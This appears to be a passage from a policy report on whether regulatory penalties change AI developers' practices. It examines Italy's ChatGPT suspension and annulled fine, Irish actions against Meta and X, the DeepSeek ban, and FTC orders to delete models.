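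The same team, Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan, interviewed managers at 35 chemical and electroplating facilities for *Motivating Management* (2005). They found that the overall effect of sustained inspection and enforcement mattered far more than any particular penalty, whether against the manager's own company or another. Every kind of deterrence was a much greater concern for small and medium-sized companies than for large ones.

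### Cookie fines and websites that nobody fined

The closest evidence from technology concerns cookies, the small files that websites use to recognize and track visitors. In January 2022, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, announced fines against Google and Facebook for making cookies easier to accept than to refuse. Many other websites did the same.

*Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) examined illow, which provides consent banners to other websites. In August 2022 illow added a "Reject All" button for visitors covered by the GDPR, and the study attributes this directly to the French fines. Visitors chose the button in 20% of cases. Visitors in other countries continued to see a banner without it.

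The wider timing is also consistent with an effect from the fines. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026), based on a crawl of 11,364 websites, found that reject buttons spread fastest between January and December 2022, when 7.5% more sites began to offer one. But the CNIL had also issued new guidelines in October 2020, and DataGuidance's *France* reports that the regulator sent 94 formal notices to organizations after the guidelines took effect in March 2021. Some of the sites that changed in 2022 may have been responding to the guidelines or to a private notice, and there is no comparison group to separate these causes from the fines.

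*Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) concluded that most sites comply quickly once a ruling makes clear that a particular banner design is illegal. But it also found that 6.3% of EU websites used "cookie paywalls", another way to keep tracking people, which typically make visitors accept tracking or pay. The first study of the practice had found them on 0.7% of sites, though the samples differ, so the true growth may be smaller. In September 2025 the CNIL fined Google, the best-known target of the earlier fines, another €325 million, partly for breaking cookie rules (CNIL, *Cookies and tracking devices*).

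A reject button is a user control, the second of the five levels of change, and a site that adds one may still collect as much data. Lukic, Miller and Skiera counted trackers in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024). Tracking increased on all kinds of website, but less on those subject to the GDPR. In one comparison, the law was associated with about three fewer trackers per site. That estimate covers the GDPR as a whole and does not isolate the effect of fines. A summary with the same title from Goethe University Frankfurt says only that fines "might have played a role".

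### Conditions for transfer to AI

Johnson compared workplaces in the same sector a few kilometers apart, and Shimshack and Ward compared mills with similar processes, but the leading AI developers are few and sell different things. Their small number helps regulators, because all of them will hear about a major case. Nearly every AI executive would recognize the suspension of ChatGPT in Italy, whereas most managers in the survey by Thornton and colleagues did not recognize the case they were asked about. However, when products differ this much, an executive can more easily decide that a case does not apply to their company. For example, a developer with no social network may think Ofcom's investigation of X has little to do with its own business.

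The thousands of smaller companies that build products on other companies' models more closely resemble the industries in these studies. Many may change only when their supplier does, as websites did when illow added its button. An enforcement action that changes the default settings of a widely used model could therefore affect companies that have never heard of the action, though this would not be evidence that they had become more careful.

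Companies can more easily respond to a penalty against another company when the standard is clear. A mill has a numerical limit on its discharges, and anyone can see whether a cookie banner has a reject button. Some demands on AI companies are similarly concrete, such as adding an age check or publishing a privacy notice, so other companies can learn exactly what to do from a penalty against one. It is much harder to specify how much testing a frontier model needs before release. A competitor that sees a fine for inadequate testing may not know whether its own tests would pass, and may hire lawyers instead of testers. Johnson did find improvements beyond the violations named in a press release, but these also involved written safety standards.

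Regulators inspected each mill about once a year and received monthly reports from it. OSHA visited a tiny share of workplaces, so deterrence evidently doesn't require frequent visits to every company, but its routine inspections could reach any of them. AI cases have more often begun with a scandal, as those against ChatGPT in Italy and Grok in Britain did, and a company might conclude that avoiding headlines matters more than avoiding violations. The weaker effect of pollution fines in their second year and the interviews by Gunningham and colleagues also suggest that a single famous case will change behavior less than steady enforcement. Gunningham and colleagues also found that large companies worry less about deterrence, which is another reason to expect a modest effect on the biggest developers.

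**Harm to customers or to outsiders.** Users whose conversations leak and parents whose child comes to harm while using a chatbot have a direct reason to leave, so a developer could lose business when such cases are publicized. Most people shown in sexualized deepfakes are not customers of the image generator, nor are the victims of a cyberattack that a model helped carry out. If the British and environmental results carry over, publicity alone will do little to deter harms to outsiders, and regulators will have to rely on fines they can collect or on suspending the product.

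Employees could be an exception. AI researchers with scarce skills have bargaining power even without a union, and a developer might fear losing them after a scandal. But the workers in Johnson's study were protecting themselves from injury, while an AI researcher who resigned over deepfakes would be acting to protect other people. Interviews with AI practitioners are better evidence of how often researchers resign for such reasons than studies of factories are.

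## European data protection orders against ChatGPT, Meta, X and DeepSeek

The ChatGPT case in Italy is unusually easy to check because the Garante published its demands and OpenAI's reply to each one. The case went from an emergency order to a fine and then to a court judgment, so a suspension and a fine can be compared at the same company.

### ChatGPT's four weeks offline

On 20 March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers, including 440 people in Italy. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, began investigating after press reports about the bug, but its objections went well beyond it. On 30 March its president issued an interim order that barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy.

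The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that later imposed the fine, gives four grounds for this order. OpenAI had not properly informed people about its use of their data, it lacked a legal basis for training models on those data, ChatGPT produced false information about people, and nothing stopped young children from signing up.

OpenAI could not run ChatGPT in Italy without processing data from its users there, so it withdrew the service. The Decoder (2023) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that it would "of course defer" to the Italian government. About 1.8 million people in Italy had used ChatGPT that month.

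On 3 April OpenAI offered to meet the Garante. Its executives spoke with the commissioners by video on 5 April, and it sent letters on the next two days offering to cooperate. On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). It would lift the suspension once OpenAI met the first seven, which were due by 30 April. The other two had later deadlines. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, and ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) quoted OpenAI as saying it had "met or clarified" the issues.

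Some of the conditions probably came from OpenAI. The Garante wrote in April that it was acting in light of the concrete measures OpenAI had said it was willing to take, and OpenAI later described its letters as commitments that had led to the order. OpenAI's fast compliance is therefore weaker evidence of a regulator's power than if the Garante had written the conditions alone.

The table sets each condition beside OpenAI's response, with its place on the five-level scale of change.

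| What the Garante demanded | What OpenAI did | Level of change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A public notice explaining how OpenAI uses personal data to train models, including data about people who do not use ChatGPT | Published a privacy policy and help pages covering training | Notices and paperwork |
| 2. A tool for anyone, user or not, to object to training on data about them that OpenAI got from third parties | Offered Europeans a web form for objections and deletion requests | User controls |
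| 3. A tool to correct false output about a person, or to erase the data if correction is impossible | Accepted requests by email or web form, and said it was still researching correction | User controls, with some effect on model outputs |
| 4. A link to the notice before registration, and a display of it to returning users | Added links to the home, login and registration pages, and a pop-up window for existing users | Notices and paperwork |
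| 5. No more reliance on a contract as the legal basis for training on users' data, but on consent or legitimate interest | Chose legitimate interest | Notices and paperwork |
| 6. An easy way for users to keep their conversations out of training | Linked an opt-out form from its terms, privacy policy and FAQ | User controls |
| 7. An age gate that excludes minors by the age they declare | Refused anyone who gave an age under 13, and had those aged 13 to 17 confirm a parent's consent | Product availability |
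| 8. A plan for real age verification by 31 May, in operation from 30 September | Chose an outside company, Yoti, to verify ages in Italy | Product availability |
| 9. An information campaign in the main Italian media by 15 May, with content agreed with the Garante | Ran an interview and newspaper notices without the Garante's agreement | Notices and paperwork, not fulfilled |

Legitimate interest, the legal basis in the fifth row, lets a company use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned, who can object to the use. This was by far the easier choice for OpenAI, because asking everyone whose name appears on the web for permission would have been impractical.

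Four of the nine conditions concerned notices and paperwork, three concerned user controls and two concerned who could use the product. None required OpenAI to retrain or delete a model, and none concerned testing before release.

At least one condition also became weaker in practice. The Garante's press release, *ChatGPT* (2023), announced that Italian users would have to declare they were over 18. OpenAI's age gate admitted teenagers who said a parent had agreed, and nobody contacted the parent. The Garante let the service return anyway, and later counted the gate in OpenAI's favor when calculating the fine.

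### What OpenAI called impossible and what it left undone

OpenAI told the Garante that it is not technically possible to make a large language model completely accurate. If someone complains about a false statement, the company first tries to correct the model with further training. If that fails, it blocks the person's information from ChatGPT's answers, which may protect the person well enough but does not change the model.

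OpenAI handles deletion requests in a similar way. It said that it keeps the data out of ChatGPT's answers and filters them out when training future models. It argued that personal data "dematerialize" once it converts text into tokens, the numerical fragments from which a model learns. If that is wrong, the existing models still contain data that people have asked OpenAI to delete. OpenAI also said that it could not exclude all personal information from training, because a model needs it to learn how language works and to understand users' questions.

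In November 2024 the Garante acknowledged that OpenAI had taken some measures to reduce the effects of false output, but it described the legal question about accuracy as far from settled and passed it to the Irish authority.

There is some evidence of deeper changes to training data and model outputs. OpenAI told the Garante that it left out websites containing large amounts of personal data and trained its models to refuse requests for private information. However, it said it had taken many of these steps before the ban, some as early as GPT-3, announced in 2020. In November 2023 it also described GPTBot, a program that collects web pages for training and can be blocked by website owners. None of the nine conditions required such a program, so its connection with the case is uncertain. At a hearing in April 2024, OpenAI said the Garante's guidance had helped it improve data protection in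 its models, but it had an obvious interest in saying so while a fine was pending.

The information campaign was the clearest failure. On 15 May 2023 OpenAI placed notices in the print editions of *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*. It also cited an interview in *La Repubblica* with Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, set up a web page and proposed a video. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not agreed the content with it, and in June it called the company's further plans for television and newspapers below expectations. OpenAI replied that it had no marketing department and had misunderstood the order.

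This failure mattered because the campaign was the only measure meant to reach people who had never used ChatGPT. OpenAI said that over 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources, which contain information about many such people. They could now object, but only if they knew that they could, and the Garante pointed out that they received no other information.

The timing of the failure suggests that OpenAI may also have been more willing to comply when its access to the Italian market depended on it. OpenAI met the seven conditions for ChatGPT's return, or at least met them well enough, but failed one of the two that fell due afterward. The other later condition complicates this explanation, since OpenAI did introduce age verification, announcing its choice of Yoti on 29 September, the day before the deadline.

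### Which changes the ban caused and how far they spread

OpenAI told the Garante that users had been able to keep their conversations out of training since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, at first by writing to its support staff and from February 2023 through an online form. The opt-out therefore predated the ban, though the ban may have made it easier to find. This also lends some support to Murati's statement that the chat-history switch of April 2023 came from earlier work.

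OpenAI had also begun work on the legal basis well before the ban. It said that it and its outside lawyers started documenting its reliance on legitimate interest on 11 January 2023, and the first draft is dated 24 February. The Garante considered this too late because the service had launched three months earlier.

The case for the Garante's influence is much stronger for two other changes, the opt-out for people who don't use ChatGPT and the age checks. OpenAI confirmed at the hearing that non-users had no way to opt out before the Garante intervened. Before the ban, OpenAI also did not check ages and relied on an email address where people could report that a child under 13 had given it personal data. OpenAI maintained that neither Italian law nor the GDPR requires age verification and that it had complied voluntarily, so it is hard to believe that it would have introduced the checks that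 year without pressure.

The new notice for non-users probably belongs with these two changes. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) noted that the new information page addressed both users and non-users of ChatGPT. OpenAI argued that it had been open about its training data for years in research papers and blog posts. The Garante answered that ordinary people had no reason to look there for information about their own data.

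OpenAI extended several changes beyond Italy. The April order required the new tools "at least" for people connecting from Italy, so OpenAI could have limited them to that country, but it offered its objection form to Europeans generally. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI applied its changes across Europe. According to the Garante's statement in ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023), OpenAI also gave some of the additional information to users outside Europe.

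Age verification did not spread in the same way. OpenAI's documents describe a system for users in Italy only. After a short trial, it offered three methods: an age estimate from a selfie, a scan of an identity document, or a small temporary credit card charge. The selfie method had an average error of 1.79 years, which is large for telling a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old.

Cost probably explains much of the difference. Showing the same web page across a whole continent costs a company almost nothing, and the GDPR applies throughout the EU anyway. An identity check costs money and may put off new users, so a company has good reason to confine it to the country that requires it. Other regulators may also have contributed to the wider changes. Within weeks of the ban, authorities in several other European countries were investigating ChatGPT, and OpenAI would have expected them to ask for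 similar notices and forms.

It is less certain whether the changes lasted. In its November 2024 decision, the Garante treated the notices and age gates as real improvements, and OpenAI had said at the hearing that the measures were now part of how the company worked. But the Garante relied largely on OpenAI's letters and documents. To find out whether an objection form works, someone would have to submit requests and then check what ChatGPT says about the people who made them.

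### The fine and its annulment

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned, and on 26 January 2024 it formally accused OpenAI of breaking the GDPR. On 2 November it decided on a €15 million fine, about 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023, and it announced the fine on 20 December. Of the total, €9 million was for the undocumented legal basis, the poor privacy notice and the missing age checks, €5.68 million was for the failed information campaign, and €320,000 was for not reporting the March 2023 bug to the Garante.

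The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites. OpenAI could have settled the dispute by paying half the fine within 60 days, but it went to court.

On 21 March 2025 the court in Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a bank or insurance guarantee for the full amount. OpenAI's appeal automatically suspended the order to run a campaign. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the entire decision, so OpenAI owed nothing and the Garante never got the campaign it had first demanded in April 2023.

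OpenAI won because of the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule. Under this rule, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases, in cooperation with the other national authorities concerned. The rule does not apply to companies with no EU establishment, so each national authority can act against them on its own territory.

OpenAI had no recognized EU establishment when the Garante suspended ChatGPT. It had registered an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the ban, but the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) did not formally recognize the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment until 15 February 2024. The Garante had made its formal accusation 20 days before that recognition and reached its decision more than eight months after it.

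The Garante argued that it could still punish violations OpenAI had completed before Ireland's DPC took over. The failure to report the bug, for example, was complete on 23 March 2023, when the 72-hour deadline passed. The Garante sent the DPC only the violations it considered ongoing, such as false output.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court that heard the case, rejected this distinction. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has made a final decision. The EDPB wrote that the opinion "mainly" concerns continuing violations. The Garante had read this as limiting it to those violations, but the judge disagreed because "mainly" does not mean "only".

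There was also a practical objection to making jurisdiction depend on whether a violation was finished. A court would have to examine the substance of an accusation before deciding who was entitled to investigate it, as the trade publication PPC Land (2026) explains. According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), other national authorities had already handed their files on OpenAI to the DPC.

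The court did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law or examine the other nine grounds of OpenAI's appeal, and the DPC can take up the accusations. The judgment also did not affect the 2023 emergency order. The Garante said in March 2026 that it could not decide whether to appeal until it had seen the court's reasons, which became public on 28 May. ADVANT Nctm's analysis of 17 June mentions no appeal and says the court has "(for now)" closed the Italian part of the case.

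The argument about jurisdiction would have failed if the Garante had issued a final decision in the ten and a half months between the ban and the DPC's recognition of OpenAI's subsidiary. Under the judgment, a company under investigation can move its case to another country by establishing itself there before the investigation ends. The court did not find that OpenAI intended this, and OpenAI said it was already preparing to open the subsidiary when the bug occurred.

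In the compliance inequality, the chance that this fine would survive turned out to be zero, while the loss of market access was immediate. OpenAI made nearly all of its documented changes before the Garante formally accused it. Shimshack and Ward found no effect from orders without fines at American paper mills, but those orders did not close the mills. The annulment does little to weaken this kind of pressure, because the GDPR still lets national authorities take urgent temporary measures against a company whose lead regulator is in another country.

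### Europe's other ChatGPT investigations

Italy was the only European country to reach a final decision on the launch of ChatGPT. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a commentary written just after the annulment, reports that the Spanish and Polish authorities, France's CNIL and several German state authorities all opened investigations in 2023. None had published a final decision on the launch period by March 2026. Some of these investigations may have stalled because of the same transfer to Ireland that defeated the Garante's case.

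The EDPB set up a taskforce on 13 April 2023 to coordinate the national investigations. Its report, published in May 2024, offered only preliminary views. The taskforce observed that OpenAI trains its models to generate text, not necessarily correct information, but that users are likely to believe the output anyway. It therefore wanted OpenAI to explain clearly how unreliable the answers can be, and added that such a warning does not release the company from its duty to keep personal data accurate. The report was useful guidance for any developer but did not require anyone to change a product.

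### Meta's pause and X's undertaking

Meta and X already had Irish establishments when they wanted to train models on Europeans' posts, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission was clearly the authority in charge. It obtained changes from both companies without imposing a fine.

Meta planned to train its language models on public content that adults in Europe had shared on Facebook and Instagram. It agreed to pause in June 2024, after what the Cross-Border Data Forum commentary calls "intensive engagement" with the DPC. During the pause, the DPC asked the EDPB for a formal opinion on AI and data protection. The EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024, which gave Europe its first common framework for applying the GDPR to the training and deployment of AI models. Among other questions, the opinion covers when a developer can rely on legitimate interest, the legal basis OpenAI had chosen.

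Meta started training in May 2025, nearly a year late. By then it had improved its notices and its procedure for objecting, and had added technical protections such as removing identifying details from the data and filtering the model's output. These protections are at the fourth level of change, training data or model outputs, which the Italian conditions had barely addressed.

The commentary's conclusion that Meta resumed under conditions that "bore little resemblance to its original proposal" seems too strong. The listed improvements made the plan safer and easier to refuse, but Meta still trained on Europeans' public posts, and people who disliked this still had to object. The eleven-month delay is better evidence of the DPC's influence, because a company that is ready to train a model does not normally wait that long without a reason. Even so, the pause applied only to content from Europe,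 so Meta could still train on posts from elsewhere.

Unlike Meta, X started training before the DPC was satisfied. In August 2024 the DPC urgently applied to the Irish High Court to stop X from using EU users' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company xAI. The case ended in September on the basis that X would permanently stop using certain posts. It was the first time a lead authority had used these powers against an AI product.

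As written, X's promise is the largest change in any of these European cases, because it removed data from training altogether. It is also one of the hardest to verify, because an outsider can't easily tell which posts went into a model. The promise covered only particular posts. Grok may also have learned from some of them before X stopped using them, and stopping does not by itself remove what a model has already learned.

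Meta agreed to wait after discussions with the DPC, but X gave its undertaking only after the DPC went to court. A court application is public and a much more serious threat than a letter. It's unclear how much the publicity mattered, because X also faced a possible binding court order.

### Why DeepSeek stayed out

In early 2025 the Garante issued the same kind of interim order against DeepSeek that it had issued against ChatGPT. According to the Garante's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026), the order restricted the processing of Italian users' data by the two Chinese companies that run the chatbot, which had been downloaded millions of times within days. OpenAI had returned to Italy after four weeks, but more than a year after the DeepSeek order, the Cross-Border Data Forum commentary described that ban as still in force and attributed it to a failure to engage with the GDPR's requirements.

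The most obvious difference between OpenAI and DeepSeek is that OpenAI cooperated. It asked for a meeting four days after the order and was soon discussing what it would change. But this does not explain why DeepSeek, which presumably had its reasons, did not do the same.

One likely reason DeepSeek did not make changes, as the other companies did, is that it had less revenue at stake. OpenAI had started selling ChatGPT subscriptions two months before Italy's ban and was setting up a European subsidiary. Meta and X earn advertising revenue from Europeans and have offices in Dublin. DeepSeek's chatbot was free, so by leaving Italy the company lost users and attention but probably little income, and even inexpensive changes may not have been worthwhile.

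Compliance may also have been harder for DeepSeek. OpenAI could satisfy the Garante mostly with notices, forms and an age gate. A company that runs its service from China also has to meet the GDPR's rules on sending personal data abroad, and a better privacy notice alone does not satisfy those rules. DeepSeek may have considered these demands and decided it could not meet them.

Regulators also have less power over a company with no presence in Europe. The DPC could take X to court in Dublin, where X has its European headquarters. The Garante would find it much harder to collect a fine from a company in China, so restricting the service was its most practical option. It did the same in 2025 to Clothoff, an app that generates fake nude images and is run by a company based in the British Virgin Islands.

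The documented effect on DeepSeek is therefore that its app became less available in one country, Italy. This may have protected the data of Italians who would otherwise have used the app. The ban did not change how DeepSeek builds its models, and because the company publishes them for anyone to download, people in Italy can still run them on their own computers or use them through another provider. Banning an app gives a regulator little influence over a developer that does not need that country's market.

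Four companies are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. All three companies that adapted had a European business to protect and either had or were preparing a European establishment, so the two explanations cannot be separated.

### What other developers took from the ChatGPT case

The suspension of ChatGPT does not seem to have strongly deterred other companies, which would otherwise have settled their own training plans with regulators in advance. Every large developer must have known by mid-2023 that European authorities objected to training on personal data without proper notice and a clear legal basis. Yet a year later the DPC had to persuade Meta to pause its plans and had to take X to court, and in 2025 DeepSeek reached millions of people without satisfying the Garante. Some developers may have quietly changed their plans after the Italian order, but they would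 be much harder to find than those that did not.

The Cross-Border Data Forum commentary is more optimistic. It argues that the 2023 investigations helped push OpenAI and other large AI companies to establish themselves in Europe, appoint data protection officers and publish European privacy policies, and that the companies would not have done any of this voluntarily. OpenAI registered its Irish subsidiary before the ban, which contradicts part of that claim, but the investigations may still have sped up the later steps.

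Developers may also have learned a lesson regulators did not intend. ADVANT Nctm advises AI companies that the choice of a European home country, and how quickly the regulator there recognizes it, is "a strategic lever for risk management". A developer that follows this advice will deal with one authority instead of around thirty, and need not change its models.

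## US orders to delete models and algorithms

Since 2019, the FTC has ordered companies to destroy models, which no European authority made OpenAI, Meta or X do. The remedy, known as model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement, requires a company to delete unlawfully obtained data and any model or algorithm it built with that data. On the five-level scale, this is a change to training data or model outputs, a deeper change than nearly everything OpenAI did for the Garante. It is much less certain whether the remedy has changed how other companies train their models.

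### How a deletion order works

The best-documented case is Everalbum, a San Francisco company that ran a photo storage app called Ever. In 2017 it added a feature that grouped pictures by the faces in them. The FTC alleged that Everalbum told users it would apply face recognition only if they chose it. But the company switched the feature on automatically for everyone outside three US states and the European Union, and at first gave them no way to switch it off. It also kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, and used customers' pictures to train face recognition software.

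FTC staff investigated, drafted a complaint and negotiated a settlement before announcing the case. In the *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations and gave up its right to challenge the order in court. The commissioners provisionally accepted the settlement in January 2021, published it for 30 days of public comment, and made it final in May.

The order required Everalbum to destroy its "Affected Work Product", meaning every model or algorithm that the company had built, "in whole or in part", with biometric information from Ever's users. The words "in part" make the definition broad enough to cover a model trained on a million lawful photographs and one from Ever.

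Everalbum had 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. It had 90 days to delete the Affected Work Product and any face embeddings (numerical descriptions of a face) it had made without the user's express consent. For each deletion, it had to send the FTC a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep material it had another legal duty to preserve, such as evidence for a lawsuit, but it had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why.

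For 20 years, the order requires the company to get express consent before it trains face recognition on its app users' biometric data, except for products it offers only outside the United States. The FTC can demand records, interview employees and pose as a customer. The company also had to file a sworn compliance report after one year.

Everalbum, which had by then renamed itself Paravision, stated in the report that it had confirmed all the required deletions to the FTC on time. Its chief executive swore to the report on 5 May 2022. The published version omits how many models the company destroyed and what those models did. Outsiders cannot verify the deletion and have only the company's word for it, though a false statement would have been a crime.

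Deleting everything it had built from its users' photos doesn't seem to have hurt Paravision's business much, and the company apparently still had a competitive product a year later. It had closed the Ever app in September 2020, more than three months before the FTC announced the case, and now sold face recognition only to businesses and governments. It swore that it had not trained the technology it was selling on Ever's data. Instead it used public datasets, pictures of employees who had agreed in writing, and images from suppliers outside the United States and Europe whose contracts required them to obtain consent. It also described its software as among the highest ranked in the world.

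The consent contracts are the kind of change in training practice a regulator would want, but the order may not have caused it. Paravision published AI principles in August 2020, before the FTC announced anything, though quite possibly while the investigation was under way. The contracts also rely on suppliers abroad to get consent, which the FTC would find harder to check.

### The orders from 2019 to 2024

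Two papers by law professors, *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) and *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025), trace the remedy's history. The table draws on both. Each company in the table also had to delete some or all of the underlying data.

| Company and year of final order | Alleged conduct | Models it had to delete | Known follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Took data on over 50 million Facebook users through an app that claimed not to collect identifiable information | Any algorithms or equations derived from the data | The company had already shut down in 2018 |
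| Everalbum, 2021 | Misled users about face recognition and about deleting their photos | Any built with users' biometric information | Sworn confirmation and a public compliance report |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo, 2022 | Collected children's data through a weight-loss app without proper notice to parents or their consent | Any built with the children's data | None known |
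| Edmodo, 2023 | Collected children's data through an education platform without parents' consent | Any built with the unlawfully collected data | None known |
| Ring, 2023 | Gave employees and contractors access to private videos from customers' home cameras | Any built by reviewing the recordings, unless deletion was technically infeasible | None known |
| Rite Aid, 2024 | Used face recognition that wrongly identified customers as likely criminals | Any derived from the customer images | None known |
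| Avast, 2024 | Sold browsing data after claiming that its products would block tracking | Any models, algorithms or software based on the data | None known |

The last column is mostly empty because the FTC does not normally publish compliance reports. *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* reports that the agency agreed to publish Everalbum's report after the World Privacy Forum, a privacy group, asked for it. In other cases, people have to file freedom-of-information requests. The public can't tell whether the remaining companies complied in full.

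The FTC used the remedy more often and more broadly over time. By March 2025, Lee had counted at least nine settlements that included it after the Cambridge Analytica order. Rite Aid, for example, had to tell any outside company that had received its customer images to delete them and any models derived from them. Those companies had not signed the settlement, so it is unclear what the FTC could have done if they had refused.

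### Why leading developers have escaped

No developer of a leading general-purpose model appears to have received a deletion order. Amazon probably came closest. On 31 May 2023 the FTC announced one case against Ring, an Amazon subsidiary that had to delete models, and another over Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. In the Alexa case, the FTC alleged that Amazon had unlawfully kept children's voice recordings and used them to train its speech recognition. The order still let Amazon keep its existing models and only barred it from using deleted recordings to build or improve models.

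Two of the largest technology companies also kept their algorithms when the FTC fined them in 2019. The FTC fined Google over children's data on YouTube, and it fined Facebook over its privacy practices. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, objected that the fine on Google would not undo the improvements YouTube's recommendation algorithm had gained from unlawfully collected data.

Other authorities and private plaintiffs have asked for the remedy against large developers. Texas sought it in a 2022 lawsuit over Meta's face recognition, but settled without it. *The New York Times* has asked a court to order the destruction of OpenAI models trained on its articles. In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator did order Alipay to destroy a model, but this too was a specialized one. It predicted which customers would run short of money, and Alipay had built it with data from about 40 million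 users of another payment service.

One likely reason for the gap is that the FTC has relied on companies not to resist. Cambridge Analytica was defunct and did not contest its order, and the others settled. A company whose business depends on one model would have a strong reason to go to court, where the FTC might lose. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that the FTC could not use its main injunction power to recover money for past conduct. Wilf-Townsend thinks deletion orders survive that ruling because they concern future use of a model, but found in 2025 that no court had yet ruled on model deletion.

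For a leading developer, then, the loss in the compliance inequality is enormous, but the chance of suffering it is small and largely unknown. If a model is worth $5bn and its developer sees a 0.1% chance of a deletion order that survives in court, the expected loss is $5m. That could justify a careful check of data sources, but a developer that thinks the FTC would never issue such an order will put the expected loss at zero.

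### Whether deletion fits the offense

Wilf-Townsend's main objection is that the remedy can be far out of proportion to the offense. He calls the FTC's standard wording a "no bad bytes" rule, because any amount of unlawful data requires deleting the whole model. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and the complete works of Shakespeare come to about 1.18 million, or 0.000009% of that. If including Shakespeare had been illegal, OpenAI would have had to delete GPT-4, but it could then have trained nearly the same model without his works. The penalty would therefore have depended on the cost of retraining and the sales lost in the meantime, not on the seriousness of the offense.

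In ordinary disgorgement, by contrast, a court takes the profit that a wrongdoer made from the wrong, and must find a reasonable link between the two. Wilf-Townsend argues that judges considering model deletion should ask how culpable the company was, compare the hardship on each side, and look for milder alternatives. He worries most about private lawsuits, in which someone with a tiny claim could threaten a developer's main asset and extract a large settlement. He accepts that the FTC's cases were plausibly proportionate, since the models of Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum probably owed much of their value to the unlawful data.

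A dataset's share of the training data is a poor guide to the value it adds, however. Lee gives the example of CoCounsel, a legal assistant that Thomson Reuters based on GPT-4 and refined with over 30,000 legal questions. Those questions are a tiny fraction of the model's training data, but lawyers pay for what they add. Lee thinks deletion could be justified if the company had obtained the questions illegally.

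Lee argues that model deletion often fails to address the harm or reach the company responsible for it. Rite Aid bought its face recognition from two outside vendors and used it mostly in stores in areas where white residents were not the largest group. Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. They called the police on a Black woman whom the system had matched to a picture of someone described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Much of the harm came from how Rite Aid chose to use the software, and would have remained a problem even if the system had been perfectly accurate.

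The deletion clause in the Rite Aid order did little about the false matches. It covered models derived from the images Rite Aid had collected, so it applied to the vendors' model that produced those matches only if the vendors had used the images to improve it. Rite Aid did not develop such models itself, so Lee concludes that it lost nothing under this clause. The order's five-year ban on face recognition addressed the problem much more directly.

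In other cases, a deletion order could hurt the wrong company. A supplier might collect data illegally and assure a developer that everyone had consented. The developer would lose its model, and its customers would lose any products they had built on it, while the supplier would have no model to delete. Still, a developer that knows this could happen has a reason to investigate its suppliers, which is roughly what the FTC wants. Whether the order is fair depends on whether the developer could have discovered the illegal collection.

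Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, defended the remedy by arguing that companies that collect data illegally "should not be able to profit from either the data or any algorithm" they develop with it (quoted by the law firm Mintz, 2024). In *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, Chopra (2021) likewise wanted the FTC to take away face recognition technology that companies had built by unlawfully collecting people's images. If Everalbum had deleted only the photos, it would have kept the face recognition technology it built with them. A model can also reveal its training data after the company deletes the originals. Google researchers, for example, extracted over 10,000 memorized passages from ChatGPT.

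Defenders of deletion orders have the stronger case when a company builds a specialized model mainly from unlawful data, as Everalbum apparently did. Critics are more persuasive about general-purpose models, which learn from so many sources that some unlawful data is almost inevitable. But exempting these models would most protect the biggest developers, which have the largest and least well documented datasets.

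*Algorithmic Disgorgement is Bad for Science and Society* (Straub, 2023) proposed making the model or data public instead of destroying it. This would preserve useful work but would be a poor way to protect people whose faces a company had collected without permission. In a *Scaling Laws* podcast episode, Frazier and Lee (2026) discussed narrower remedies, such as machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a finished model. A regulator that accepted unlearning would need a way to test whether it had worked.

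### Evidence of changes at other companies

Slaughter hoped deletion orders would convince companies that illegal data collection was "not worth it". No study appears to have measured whether they did. Wilf-Townsend collects many predictions that model deletion will deter misconduct and makes a good argument that it should deter more than deleting data alone, but these are arguments about incentives. Johnson could count violations at workplaces near a penalized employer because OSHA inspected them, but the FTC does not routinely inspect training data, so no comparable record exists.

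Law firms noticed the orders, and Mintz told clients that algorithmic disgorgement was an increasingly important part of the FTC's enforcement. Such notes are useful evidence that news of the orders spread. This can't be assumed, since Thornton and colleagues' survey shows that managers are often unaware of even serious penalties against other companies. But law firms also write these notes to attract business, and a client who reads one may not change any of its datasets.

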